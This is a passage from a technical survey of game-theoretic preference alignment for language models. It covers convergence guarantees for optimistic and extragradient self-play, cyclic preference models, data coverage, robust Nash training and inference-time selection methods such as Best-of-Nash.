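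On A, B and C, the first extragradient step with η = 1 lowered the distance from 0.0872 to 0.0861, while the plain step raised it to 0.0883. The exact proximal step with τ = 1 also reached 0.0861, so one trial step works nearly as well as solving the game.

Near the winner, we can calculate how much the distance changes per round once the early rounds have passed.

| Step size η | Plain self-play | Extragradient | Optimistic |
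|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1% | −1% | −1% |
| 4 | +16% | −13% | −20% |
| 8 | +64% | −23% | +128% |

Both corrections fail if the step is too large. In this game, the optimistic update moves outward when η exceeds about 5.8, and the extragradient update does so when η exceeds 10. However, the optimistic update needs only one new set of win rates per round, while the extragradient update needs two.

### Optimistic Nash Policy Optimization

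*Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* presents Optimistic Nash Policy Optimization (ONPO), which applies the optimistic update to the original game, without a penalty. ONPO reduces the error of the average policy from order 1/√T to order 1/T.

1. *Regret depends on forecast errors.* If r_t is the list of win rates against π_t, a standard result bounds the total regret by

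   KL(π‖π₁)/η + η · Σ_t (largest change from r_{t−1} to r_t)² − (1/4η) · Σ_t ‖π_t − π_{t−1}‖₁²,

   where π is the competing policy and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute changes in probability.

2. *In self-play, the policy's own movement causes the errors.* Win rates against π_t can't differ from win rates against π_{t−1} by more than ‖π_t − π_{t−1}‖₁.

3. *The two sums cancel.* If η is at most 1/2, the negative sum is at least as large as the positive one, apart from a small term for the first round.

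Total regret therefore stays below a fixed number however many rounds are played, and dividing by the number of rounds, T, gives the 1/T rate. The argument doesn't work for the regularised game, because the penalty adds a change in log-probabilities to the forecast error, and the negative sum can't cancel that change.

The theorem states a gap of at most 4√D/T, where D is the largest possible divergence from the starting policy. But D is at least ln n for n responses, so the step size is at its cap of 1/2 whenever there is more than one response, and the proof then supports only (4D + 1)/T. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) runs almost the same update on N sampled responses, and its number of rounds grows in proportion to 2 ln N + 1/2, which agrees with the corrected bound. The correction is trivial for three responses but large for text. Starting from a uniform policy over every possible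 200-token response, reaching a gap of 0.1 would take about 1,900 rounds by the stated bound and about 87,000 by the corrected one, compared with 433,000 for plain self-play.

Ha proves that the same update has bounded regret in games with any number of players and any payoffs, but the proof doesn't give the size of the bound. The preference game is much easier, because the argument above gives the bound explicitly.

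All of these guarantees cover the average policy. The more recent *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (2026) adds an optimistic correction to a game that allows for uncertainty about the preferences, and its bound on the duality gap also applies to the average policy.

### Extragradient Preference Optimization

Zhou and colleagues obtain a guarantee for the final policy by applying the extragradient update to the regularised game. Their method, EGPO, uses

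π̂_t(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) · π_ref(y)^(ητ) · exp(η · P(y ≻ π_t))
π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) · π_ref(y)^(ητ) · exp(η · P(y ≻ π̂_t)).

The first line alone is the mirror descent update behind INPO. With the second line and exact win rates, the distance to the regularised winner is multiplied by at most 1 − ητ in each round. Nash-MD with a constant step size stops getting closer at some nonzero distance from the winner, while EGPO does so only if the win rates are noisy.

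The theorem requires η to be at most 1/(τ + 2n + 1), so the rate depends heavily on the number of responses, n. With τ = 0.1, guaranteeing a hundredfold reduction in distance takes 325 rounds for three responses and about 92,000 for a thousand. This dependence is probably an artefact of the proof, which measures the effect of a policy change by the largest row sum in the payoff table. The largest single entry is enough, and no win rate is more than 1/2 away from an even result. With exact win rates, the same argument then allows any η up to 1/(τ + 1/2), regardless of n.

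On that reading, the hundredfold reduction takes 26 rounds with τ = 0.1 and 233 with τ = 0.01. The corresponding bounds for COMAL's inner solver, which uses mirror descent without a trial step, were about 470 and 46,000 steps. An extragradient round takes twice as much computation, but the correction still greatly reduces the total when the penalty is weak. In Zhou and colleagues' simulations with ten responses, EGPO's advantage was greatest at the weakest penalty, and mirror descent did about as well when the penalty was strong.

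EGPO can also approach a winner of the original game if τ shrinks with the target gap ε. Zhou and colleagues describe the number of rounds as proportional to 1/ε, ignoring logarithms. Their formula also divides by the step size η, so with the published value of η the number of rounds is proportional to n/ε.

Most earlier methods define each new policy as the exact minimiser of a loss, but when training a neural network they only approximate it with a few gradient steps. Zhou and colleagues instead choose a loss for which one gradient step equals the exact update. It is a version of the Online IPO loss that uses three responses: y and y', drawn uniformly from all responses, and a third drawn from the opponent. The judge compares y and y' separately with the third response. Uniform sampling gives every response's log-probability the same weight in the gradient. Drawing y and y' from the policy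 would barely change the log-probabilities of rare responses, and in the simulations this variant failed to converge at a geometric rate even with exact gradients.

Uniformly sampled text would be gibberish, so the practical version samples the pair from the current policy at a temperature of 2, choosing each token from the ten most likely. The high temperature flattens the distribution, but the samples still depend on the policy and are far from uniform over sensible responses, so the equivalence with the exact update is only approximate for a language model.

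### Linear convergence without a penalty

The optimistic update's final policy can also converge in the original game. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) prove in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* that the policy's error eventually shrinks geometrically. They call the method optimistic multiplicative weights update (OMWU). The theorem assumes exact win rates, η < 1 and *full support*, meaning at least one minmax winner gives every response a positive probability.

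Convergence has two phases. Chen and colleagues illustrate them with a cycle of responses in which each always beats the next, and a starting policy that almost always gives the same response. At first, the progress per round goes up and down. Once the policy is close enough to the winner, the distance between them falls by a roughly constant factor each round.

The first phase can be long because multiplicative updates are slow to raise the probability of a rare response. Suppose a policy trained on A, B and C almost always gives A, and gives C with probability e^(−50), about one in 5 × 10²¹. C beats A 60% of the time, so with η = 0.5 each round multiplies C's probability relative to A's by e^0.05. C needs about 1,000 rounds to become common. Until then, the policy barely changes and appears to have converged, although its duality gap is 0.2.

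In what Chen and colleagues call the marginal case, the policy is near an equilibrium of the game restricted to its common responses, but some rare response would beat it. Their main technical advance is to show that the rare response's probability grows exponentially until the policy escapes this near-equilibrium. With sampled responses, the escape may never start, since the judge can't reward a response that the policy never produces. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) similarly warns that online DPO may take exponentially many rounds to find a good response that the reference policy rarely gives.

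The guaranteed rate in the second phase is proportional to η² · p³ · C², where p is the smallest probability in the winner that the method approaches and C measures how strongly the win rates react when the policy is away from equilibrium. In our example with A, B and C, p is 1/6 and the constant C is 0.15, so the guaranteed rate is about 0.0001 · η² before constant factors. The true rate for small η is about 0.01 · η². Chen and colleagues say that their analysis is not tight in either phase.

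It is still a large improvement on the best earlier bound, proved by Wei and colleagues in 2020, which contains a factor of exp(−3 ln n / p). For A, B and C, that factor is about one in 387 million, while p³ is one in 216. However, the earlier proof assumes a unique winner, which is more realistic than assuming full support. Chen and colleagues describe full support as natural and say that preference games typically have infinitely many equilibria, but Brandl and colleagues found that games with more than one maximal lottery are negligibly rare.

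### Is full support plausible?

A minmax winner with full support ties with every response, so the condition fails if even one response usually loses to the winner. If the number of voters is odd and each has a fixed ranking, the only minmax winner mixes an odd number of responses, so the condition fails for every list with an even number of responses.

Odd-length lists rarely satisfy it either. Suppose the margins are independent and each is equally likely to favour either side. The tie equations then have one solution up to scaling, and reversing all of one response's results reverses the sign of that response's entry in the solution. Every pattern of signs is therefore equally likely, but a policy needs all the entries to have the same sign. With n responses, the chance of this is 1/2^(n−1), which is one in four for three responses and one in 1,024 for eleven. Chen and colleagues avoided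 this problem in most of their simulations by choosing random policies first and then building payoff tables in which those policies tie with everything.

For text, full support is as implausible as the similar assumption behind COMAL. We could apply the theorem only to the good responses, once training has made the others rare. But even then, if the winner mixes a thousand good responses, p is at most 0.001 and p³ is at most one in a billion.

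### The guarantees side by side

These rates all assume exact win rates. D is the largest divergence from the starting policy, and the last column lists what each method requires beyond plain self-play.

| Method | Game | Policy covered | Guarantee after T rounds | Conditions | Extra cost per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | original | average | gap at most √(2 ln n / T) | uniform start, η tuned to T | none |
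| ONPO | original | average | gap at most (4D + 1)/T | η = 1/2 | a second fit to the same comparisons |
| EGPO | regularised | final | distance shrinks by 1 − ητ per round | η ≤ 1/(τ + 2n + 1) as published | new responses and verdicts for the trial policy |
| EGPO | original | final | gap ε after about n/ε rounds, ignoring logarithms | uniform reference, τ = ε/(4 ln n) | as above |
| OMWU | original | final | distance shrinks geometrically after a first phase | full support, η < 1 | the previous round's win rates |

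A method with a faster convergence rate can still have a higher bound on the number of rounds. For three responses and a gap of 0.1, the bounds are 220 rounds for plain self-play, 54 for ONPO and about 3,000 for EGPO. At a gap of 0.001, they are 2.2 million, about 5,400 and about 584,000. EGPO's bound is lower than that of plain self-play only when high accuracy is required, but it has the advantage of covering the final policy.

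OMWU's guarantee also can't hold uniformly across games. Chen and colleagues cite a 2024 result showing that the final policy of a broad class of methods, including OMWU, can converge arbitrarily slowly even when each player has only two actions.

### The language model experiments

In the ONPO experiments, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 was trained for three rounds and a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B for five. An 8-billion-parameter preference model judged eight responses per prompt, using the same tournament as INPO. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 (adjusted for length) and Arena-Hard.

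| Method | Mistral, AlpacaEval | Mistral, Arena-Hard | Llama, AlpacaEval | Llama, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated DPO | 32.0% | 22.2% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| SPPO | 33.1% | 24.5% | 38.5% | 32.9% |
| INPO | 35.3% | 25.3% | 44.2% | 37.0% |
| ONPO | 42.8% | 29.7% | 48.6% | 36.4% |

ONPO clearly leads on three of the four tests and is slightly behind INPO on the fourth. Mistral's average on six academic tests rose from 54.6 before training to 55.4 after it, so the model kept its general skills.

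*Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* presents its results as consistent with its faster rate, but the theorem can't explain them. The duality gap never exceeds 1, so a bound of (4D + 1)/T is uninformative until T exceeds 4D + 1. Even if D is only 50, that takes more than 201 rounds, and the runs lasted three and five rounds. The runs also used η = 100, while the theorem requires η to be at most 1/2, and they returned the final policy instead of the average policy that the theorem covers.

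ONPO's lead may have a simpler explanation, which is that it fits the policy to each round's comparisons twice, starting the second fit from the result of the first. The final policy therefore contains one more update than plain self-play would make from the same data, which is a big difference in a run of three rounds. ONPO also drops INPO's penalty for moving away from the reference policy. It beat the baselines at every step size tested between about 67 and 200, so its lead doesn't depend on a single step size. But the researchers didn't vary INPO's step size in the same way or give INPO the extra fit.

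Zhou and colleagues' safety experiment, in which Nash-MD-PG did poorly, isolates the correction better. They trained a Gemma model for 10 epochs with each method and kept each method's two checkpoints that did best against the starting model. A second Gemma model of the same size was the judge in both training and testing. The ranges below cover all four pairings of these checkpoints.

| Opponent | EGPO's win rate |
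|---|---|
| Starting model | 76.9–77.4% |
| Nash-MD-PG | 73.6–74.2% |
| Online IPO, pairs drawn from the policy | 64.8–66.2% |
| Mirror descent (EGPO without the trial step) | 56.4–57.9% |
| Nash-MD | 53.3–56.0% |
| Magnetic Preference Optimization | 50.6–53.1% |

The comparison with mirror descent is the most informative because both methods use the same loss and sampling scheme. EGPO's lead of about seven points over an even result suggests that the trial step helped, but it doesn't measure how fast either method was converging. EGPO's best checkpoints, from epochs 5 and 8, were about equally good, so most of the visible improvement had happened by the halfway point.

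Zhou and colleagues also see non-transitive preferences in these results, because Magnetic Preference Optimization beats Nash-MD directly but has a slightly lower win rate than Nash-MD against the starting model. Both methods beat the starting model, so this isn't a cycle. Every majority preference in their comparisons fits a single ranking, with EGPO first and the starting model last.

Nobody has reported training a language model with OMWU. Chen and colleagues say they lacked the computing resources to do so, and tested it only on simulated games with 10 responses, or 100 when a small neural network represented the policy. With 10 responses, OMWU converged geometrically in every game, while the regularised methods stopped improving at an error set by their penalty. ONPO, SPPO and Magnetic Preference Optimization failed to converge even after an extensive search over settings, possibly because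 each round allowed only ten gradient steps to fit the new policy. ONPO's failure is compatible with its high benchmark scores because those measure progress against a single opponent.

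## Estimating the game from limited comparisons (2024 to 2026)

Most of the convergence theorems so far assume exact win rates, and the simulations that support them take those rates from a known table. Developers have to estimate the table from verdicts on pairs of responses. Because n responses form about n²/2 pairs, developers rarely have a verdict on every pair and must infer the missing win rates from the verdicts they have.

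### One vector per response

A judge that reads two responses together, such as PairRM, has to run once for every pair, or 4,950 times for 100 responses. A reward model runs only once per response, or 100 times, but it can't represent a cycle. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes the General Preference Model, which also runs once per response and can represent cycles.

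The model reads the prompt and one response and outputs a vector with an even number of coordinates. In the two-dimensional case, if y has the vector (u, w) and y' has the vector (u', w'), the preference score is

s(y ≻ y') = u · w' − w · u',

and P(y ≻ y') = σ(s(y ≻ y')). Swapping the two responses changes only the sign of the score, a property called *skew-symmetry*. The probabilities for the two directions therefore always add up to one, and the judge can't favour whichever response comes first. Longer vectors contain several pairs of coordinates, and the model adds up their products with weights that depend on the prompt.

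Two coordinates are enough for A, B and C. The score is the logarithm of the odds, so the table requires ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.386 for A over B, ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.847 for B over C and ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405 for C over A. The vectors A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1.386) and C = (−0.611, −0.405) give exactly these scores:

s(A ≻ B) = 1 × 1.386 − 0 × 0 = 1.386
s(B ≻ C) = 0 × (−0.405) − 1.386 × (−0.611) = 0.847
s(C ≻ A) = (−0.611) × 0 − (−0.405) × 1 = 0.405

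If we draw the vectors as arrows from the origin, A points right, B points up, and C points down and to the left. A response beats any other whose arrow is less than half a turn anticlockwise from its own. The anticlockwise turns from A to B, B to C and C to A are all less than half a turn, so the preferences form a cycle. The Bradley–Terry model is the special case in which y has the vector (r(y), 1), which gives a score of r(y) − r(y'). Those arrows all point into the upper half of the plane, so the preferences can't form a cycle.

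Zhang and colleagues prove that vectors with 2n coordinates can reproduce any table of scores for n responses. Their construction essentially stores the table, since each response's vector contains half of its row of scores. A fixed number of coordinates can't fit every table. Two coordinates can fit any three responses, but generally not four. The practical version also rescales every vector to length one. Two coordinates then can't fit even A, B and C exactly, because the three scores would have to be proportional to the sides of a triangle, and 1.386 is more than 0.847 + 0.405. Four coordinates can fit them. The experiments used between two and eight.

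The researchers tested the General Preference Model on four artificial datasets where preferences cycle among criteria such as honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. It predicted every test verdict correctly, while a Bradley–Terry model predicted 50% to 63% of them. The paper compares the Bradley–Terry results to random guessing, but no ranking can agree with more than two of the three verdicts in a cycle, so the highest accuracy any score could reach is about 67%. The results show that the General Preference Model can represent cycles, but they don't show how common cycles are.

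The benefit for training is less clear. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B with SPPO and with their own variant of it, using judges of two sizes. After three rounds, the policies trained with the General Preference Model had higher raw win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 than those trained with Bradley–Terry judges in all four comparisons. They also gave longer answers, and after adjustment for length, the policies trained with Bradley–Terry judges had higher win rates in all four. With SPPO and the larger judge, for example, the adjusted win rates were 42.6% for Bradley–Terry and 39.5% for the General Preference Model.

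General Preference Optimization, a variant of SPPO, maximises the average score instead of the win rate. This saves computation, because a response's average score against a policy depends only on the policy's average vector. But it also changes the game's payoffs, which can change the equilibrium. The equilibrium for scores puts probabilities of 32%, 15% and 53% on A, B and C, compared with 33%, 17% and 50% for the minmax winner. The difference is small here (a duality gap of 0.017), but it can be larger when some preferences are nearly certain, because the scores are log-odds, which have no upper limit.

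### Coverage in recorded data

The General Preference Model reduces the number of times the judge runs, but someone still has to supply verdicts to train it, about 80,000 in its main benchmark test. Often these verdicts already exist, and the developer can't collect more. The question is then whether the recorded responses resemble those that matter for finding the winner. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, measure how well data from a reference policy cover another policy π with the *coverage coefficient*

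C(π) = Σ π(y)² / π_ref(y),

which is the average of π(y)/π_ref(y) over responses drawn from π. A coefficient of 1 means that the two policies are the same, and higher values mean worse coverage. With a uniform reference policy, the minmax winner for A, B and C has a coefficient of 1.17, and a policy that always gives one of the responses has a coefficient of 3. For a policy that always gives a response with a reference probability of e^(−50), the coefficient is e^50, or about 5 × 10²¹.

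If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the data only need to cover one good policy. Huang and colleagues prove that their method, χPO, then finds a policy almost as good, with an error that shrinks like √(C/M), where M is the number of recorded comparisons and C is larger when the data cover the good policy less well. χPO does this by keeping the learned policy close to the data. DPO's loss uses ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)), and χPO adds the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y) to that logarithm, which is equivalent to adding a second, stricter penalty to the KL penalty. If β = 0.05 and the data mistakenly score a rare response 1 higher than a response whose probability doesn't change, DPO can make the rare response 485 million times as likely as it was under the reference policy, while χPO makes it about 18 times as likely.

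In a summarisation test with ordinary settings, χPO and DPO performed about equally, winning 56.5% and 55.8% of comparisons against a baseline. With a tenth of the usual penalty and four passes through the data, χPO still won 51.6%, while DPO won 0.5%.

Covering the winner isn't enough in a game. Suppose there are three responses, called brief, detailed and bulleted, and two possible preference functions.

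| | Game 1 | Game 2 |
|---|---|---|
| brief beats detailed | 50% | 50% |
| brief beats bulleted | 70% | 0% |
| detailed beats bulleted | 0% | 70% |

Always giving the brief response is a minmax winner in Game 1, and always giving the detailed one is a minmax winner in Game 2. If the reference policy gives each of these half the time and never gives the bulleted response, the data cover both winners well, with a coefficient of 2. But the records contain only ties between brief and detailed, so they look the same in both games, no matter how many are collected. A policy that splits evenly between brief and detailed loses to the bulleted response 65% of the time. The best possible hedge gives the bulleted response three sevenths of the time and splits the rest evenly, and some response still beats it 59% of the time in either game.

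The Bradley–Terry model rules this example out, because two responses that tie must have equal scores and therefore the same win rate against the bulleted response. Without the Bradley–Terry assumption, the winner's win rate against one response gives no information about its win rate against another.

Huang and colleagues prove the general result with two games that differ only in their preferences. Each has a minmax winner with a coverage coefficient of at most 2, and no algorithm can have an expected duality gap below 1/16 in both, however many comparisons it has. (They define the gap as twice the one used here, so their figure is 1/8.)

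The data must therefore also cover the winner's possible challengers. One sufficient condition is *unilateral coverage*, which requires the reference policy to produce each pair of a competitor's response and a winner's response often enough. Its coefficient is the largest value of

[π(y) / π_ref(y)] · [π\*(y') / π_ref(y')]

over all competing policies π and responses y and y', where π\* is the minmax winner. For A, B and C with a uniform reference policy, it is 3 × 1.5 = 4.5.

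A self-play version of χPO needs somewhat less coverage. It fits a preference function to the records, plays against itself under that function with the stricter penalty, and returns the mixture of all its policies. Its error is small if some nearly best reply to the returned policy is close to the reference policy, so the data don't have to cover every competitor. This is still a strong assumption for language models, because the best reply may be a response that the reference policy almost never gives. If such a reply exists within divergence C of the reference policy, the error shrinks like C/√M, where M is the number of comparisons, so ten times the divergence requires a hundred times as many comparisons for the same error. In the paper's summary, the number of comparisons is proportional to C, which doesn't follow from its bound.

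According to Huang and colleagues, Ye and colleagues (2024) had already proved a similar result for the regularised game. Ye and colleagues' method keeps every preference function that is consistent with the data and chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable one. It needs only a polynomial number of comparisons under a similar coverage condition, but searching over policies and preference functions takes too much computation to carry out.

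### Collecting new comparisons

When a developer can request new verdicts, the policy can generate the responses that the records lack. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, study how quickly this works under a model much like the General Preference Model. Each response has a known list of d features, φ(y), and

P(y ≻ y') = μ(φ(y)ᵀ Θ φ(y')),

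where Θ is an unknown skew-symmetric table of d × d numbers and μ is a curve such as σ. The General Preference Model learns the vectors and fixes the table, whereas this model fixes the vectors and learns the table. The number of unknowns depends on d instead of the number of responses, so comparisons between some responses also reveal preferences between others.

The main theorem concerns the regularised game. If a policy is the equilibrium of the estimated game, the most an opponent can gain against it in the true game is proportional to the square of the estimation error, so halving the error cuts that gain to a quarter.

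1. The policy π̂ is an equilibrium of the estimated game, so no opponent scores more than 1/2 against it there. If the best opponent ρ scores 1/2 + X in the true game, X must come from error in the estimated win rate between π̂ and ρ.

2. Every skew-symmetric estimate gives π̂ a win rate of exactly 1/2 against itself. The error therefore matters only to the extent that ρ differs from π̂. If the estimation error is e and the distance between the policies is D, then X is at most about e · D.

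3. The penalty makes the payoff curved, so a best reply far from π̂ must gain a lot over π̂ itself. With a KL penalty of strength τ, X is at least τD²/2, so D is at most √(2X/τ).

Combining the last two steps gives X ≤ e · √(2X/τ), so X ≤ 2e²/τ. Without a penalty, the third step fails, and X shrinks only in proportion to e.

When the penalty is weak, the squared bound is better than the ordinary one only if the estimation error is small. With μ = σ and τ = 0.008, the τ used in Munos and colleagues' experiments, the error in the log-odds must be below about 0.016, or 0.4 percentage points for an evenly matched pair.

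Lee and colleagues use the theorem to bound the total of these gains over T rounds. One strategy always plays the equilibrium of its current estimate, and its total grows only like (log T)², compared with √T without the squared bound. Earlier proofs of such fast rates relied on the exact formula for the best reply under a KL penalty, but this one works for any strongly convex penalty. The bound also contains d⁴, where d is the number of features. With 4,096 features, the size of the internal vectors in Llama-3-8B, d⁴ is about 2.8 × 10¹⁴. A second strategy explores first and then commits to one policy. Its bounds grow faster with T but contain no explicit power of d. The coverage problem remains for both strategies, although the available responses now need to cover all the feature directions instead of all the individual responses.

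### Why it helps to see both responses

A low total can still include a few terrible rounds, which matters if users read the responses while the system is learning. In that case, the policy in each round should be good. Game theory researchers call this last-iterate convergence under *bandit feedback*, where each player draws one action per round and sees only the outcome.

*Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (Hait, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the players see each other's actions, the duality gap of their current policies can fall like t^(−1/2) after t rounds, with high probability. Fiegel and colleagues proved that if the players don't see each other's actions, this gap can't fall faster than t^(−1/3) in expectation, or t^(−1/4) with high probability. The gap of their average policies can still fall like t^(−1/2)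 in that case.

Suppose a player gives response y and learns only that it lost. The result is evidence about y's win rate against the opponent's current policy, and it becomes outdated when that policy changes. If the player also sees the opponent's response y', the result is evidence about P(y ≻ y'), which does not change between rounds, so the player can combine results from every round into one estimate of the table of these probabilities.

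Even so, the player has to choose carefully which responses to try. If both players give a random response in a fraction ε of rounds, the gap grows by about ε. Two responses that both look bad are compared in only about ε² of the rounds, so the error in their entry is about 1/(ε√t). These two terms are equal when ε = t^(−1/4), which gives the slow rate again.

Dropping bad responses doesn't work either, because a poor response can still be the opponent that matters for judging another, as the bulleted response was in the recorded data. In an example from Hait and colleagues, written here as preferences, D always beats E, D ties with F, and E beats F slightly more than half the time. E is the only response that beats F, so a system that stops trying E because it always loses to D can't find out whether always giving F is a minmax winner.

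Their algorithm therefore makes bad responses rare but never drops them. It estimates the table and solves the game with a penalty of −Σ ln π(y), which grows without limit as any probability approaches zero. It keeps the policy fixed for periods that double in length, so it solves only about log t games in t rounds.

*Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (Zhang, September 2026) lowered the bound on the gap after t rounds from about n²/√t to about √(n/t), where n is the number of responses. The new bound is the best possible apart from logarithmic factors. For a thousand responses and a gap of 0.1, it reduces the number of rounds from about 10¹⁴ to 10⁵, ignoring constants and logarithms.

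The constants are large, however. With three responses and 95% confidence, the published settings need at least 8.7 million comparisons to lower the guaranteed gap from 1 to 0.5. A developer could instead compare each of the three pairs 958 times, about 2,900 comparisons in total, and solve the estimated game. Hoeffding's inequality then guarantees a gap of at most 0.1 with the same confidence. The policy used to collect those comparisons would be poor, but that matters only if users see its responses, so a developer who finishes training before release has little need for a guarantee on every round.

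Developers also control both players in self-play, so they always see both responses, and the slow rate doesn't apply to them. *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics* (Maiti, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reaches t^(−1/4) for players who know nothing about each other, but each player observes the payoff of its whole mixed strategy. For language models, that would mean observing the exact win rate between two policies in every round, so the result isn't directly comparable with the others.

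### Preparing for errors in the estimate

More comparisons reduce random error, but they don't help if the people who use the model differ from those who judged it. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* treats the estimated preference function as the centre of a set of plausible ones. The policy must do well against the strongest opponent under the worst preference function in that set:

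max_π min_π' min_{P in the set} P_τ(π ≻ π'),

where P_τ is the penalised payoff of the regularised game. The idea resembles Ye and colleagues' method for recorded data, but here the user can choose the size of the set.

The set contains every preference function whose KL divergence from the estimate, summed over all pairs, is at most ρ. An imaginary adversary can therefore change the probabilities as long as the total divergence stays within ρ. For A, B and C, reducing C's 60% win rate against A to a tie adds 0.020 to the total, doing the same to B's 70% against C adds 0.087, and doing the same to A's 80% against B adds 0.223. With ρ = 0.1, the adversary can make either of the first two changes but not both. This value of ρ roughly matches the random error from only 15 verdicts per pair.

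If the true preferences lie in the set, the policy is guaranteed at least its worst-case payoff against any opponent. That payoff can't exceed 1/2, since the opponent can always copy the policy. Finding the best policy exactly is hard because the adversary chooses the opponent and the preferences together. The researchers therefore replace the fixed limit on divergence with a penalty per unit of divergence and solve the game with an optimistic update. Each round, they update the policy, the opponent, the preference function and the size of the penalty.

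The researchers prove that the average policy comes within about 1/√T + ρ · γ of the best worst-case payoff, where γ is the lowest price the algorithm allows. The theorem also requires γ to be at least 1/(4τ). With ρ = 0.2 and τ = 0.05, values from their experiments, ρ · γ is at least 1, so the guarantee is vacuous. An additional condition removes this term, but the researchers say their experiments do not verify the guarantees.

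The simplest experiment used 60 games with three responses in a cycle, where one majority was slim (1.5 to 4 points above even) and the other two were solid. The researchers solved the adversary's problem exactly instead of using the four-part algorithm. With ρ = 0.2, ordinary Nash training ended about 0.032 below the best worst-case payoff, and robust training closed 96% of that gap. When the preferences could differ from the estimate by only 0.05, policies trained with ρ = 0.4 were too cautious and did worse than ordinary ones in all 60 games.

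A larger test had eight candidate continuations for each of 8,000 film reviews and three simulated groups of annotators. Training used an equal mixture of the groups, and the researchers then changed the groups' weights at random. For every combination of settings in the main table, a majority preferred the robust policy to the ordinary one under at least 77% of the new weightings on average. This figure counts only how often the robust policy had a majority, so its advantage in individual comparisons could be small.

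The researchers also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to summarise Reddit posts, with PairRM supplying the preferences. Only 1.4% of the triples they checked under PairRM were cyclic, and the closest Bradley–Terry model differed from PairRM's probabilities by about 3 percentage points on average. Three other language models that weren't used in training compared the robust policy with one trained by Nash-MD-PG. The robust policy won between 58% and 73% of comparisons in five of the six tests and 49% in the other. The best value of ρ depended on the judge, which a developer wouldn't know in advance. The robust method also trains a separate opponent, whereas Nash-MD-PG uses a mixture of the current and reference policies, so the wins may not come entirely from allowing for uncertain preferences.

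## Computing the winner when the question is asked (2026)

The methods so far train a model on comparisons, then answer each prompt with a single draw from the trained model. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, by Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (September 2026), proposes leaving the model as it is. The method draws a list of candidate responses to the prompt, has a judge compare every pair, solves the resulting game and draws the answer from the solution. The list is short enough for the linear program from voting theory to solve the game exactly. The method doesn't need access to the model's parameters, so it also works for commercial models that outsiders can only prompt.

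### Best-of-N sampling

The proposal modifies a common method called *best-of-N sampling*:

1. Draw N responses from the reference policy.
2. Give each one a score with a reward model.
3. Return the response with the highest score.

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) found that increasing N first raised a model's accuracy on a set of grade-school mathematics problems and then lowered it, while the scores of the chosen responses kept rising. A longer list is more likely to contain a response that the reward model scores far too high. If one response in a thousand is like that, a list of ten contains one about 1% of the time and a list of a thousand contains one 63% of the time. Their remedy applies the stricter penalty of χPO when the model answers instead of during training, and its accuracy didn't fall as N grew.

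In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) dispute the case against best-of-N. They measure success by win rate instead of average true reward, and prove that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is then optimal under minimal conditions on the two models, while earlier alternatives are not. Best-of-N can still exploit errors in the reward model, so they also propose a variant that provably doesn't.

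### Best-of-Nash

Hosseini and colleagues' first algorithm, *Best-of-Nash*, keeps the list and replaces the scores with a game:

1. Draw N responses from the reference policy.
2. Ask the judge for P(y ≻ y') for every pair on the list.
3. Solve the linear program for the minmax winner of that table.
4. Draw the answer from the solution.

If the three draws are A, B and C, Best-of-N with Bradley–Terry scores returns A, while Best-of-Nash returns A with probability 1/3, B with probability 1/6 and C with probability 1/2.

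The draws could also have been A, A and B. Best-of-Nash would then always return A, because C, which beats A, isn't in the list. The policy that a user faces is an average over all the lists that the model might produce. The table gives the duality gap of that average when the reference policy is uniform.

| Draws | Best-of-N | Best-of-Nash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.133 | 0.133 |
| 3 | 0.081 | 0.104 |
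| 5 | 0.147 | 0.051 |
| 10 | 0.193 | 0.007 |

Best-of-N does slightly better with three draws, because it picks A often but not always. With more draws it almost always returns A, and its gap approaches 0.2. The gap for Best-of-Nash is 0.133 times the chance that at least one response is missing from the list, so it falls quickly as the number of draws grows. Drawing the same response more than once does no harm, because the copies share its probability.

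Some methods use a judge that compares pairs but need fewer comparisons. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) shuffles the candidates and goes through them once, keeping the winner of each comparison. For 64 candidates, this takes 63 comparisons, while comparing every pair takes 2,016. However, if A, B and C form a cycle, the result depends on their order. When the majority's favourite wins each comparison, the method chooses whichever of the three comes last.

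*Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) compares every pair of responses and returns the one with the most wins, without solving the game. The result is acceptable if every response is either acceptable or not and the judge always prefers an acceptable response to an unacceptable one. With five acceptable responses among 64, each acceptable one has at least 59 wins and each of the others has at most 58, even if the judge is wrong or circular about every other pair. Best-of-Nash would also return only acceptable responses here, so solving the game gains nothing when a question has right and wrong answers. Counting wins is the Copeland rule, so it can't choose between A, B and C.

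If a judge favours whichever response comes first, correcting for that bias takes more calls. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) runs the judge on each pair in both orders, keeps the verdict if it is the same both times, and picks a winner at random if it isn't. For 64 candidates, this takes 4,032 calls to the judge.

### Nash Mirror Descent

The second algorithm, *Nash Mirror Descent*, replaces the linear program with repeated updates:

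1. Draw and compare N responses as before, and start from the uniform policy over the list.
2. Run T rounds of the optimistic update behind ONPO, taking the win rates from the judge's table. The theorem uses a step size of 1/2.
3. Average the policies from all the rounds and draw the answer from the average.

Averaging is easy here, because each policy is only a list of N probabilities.

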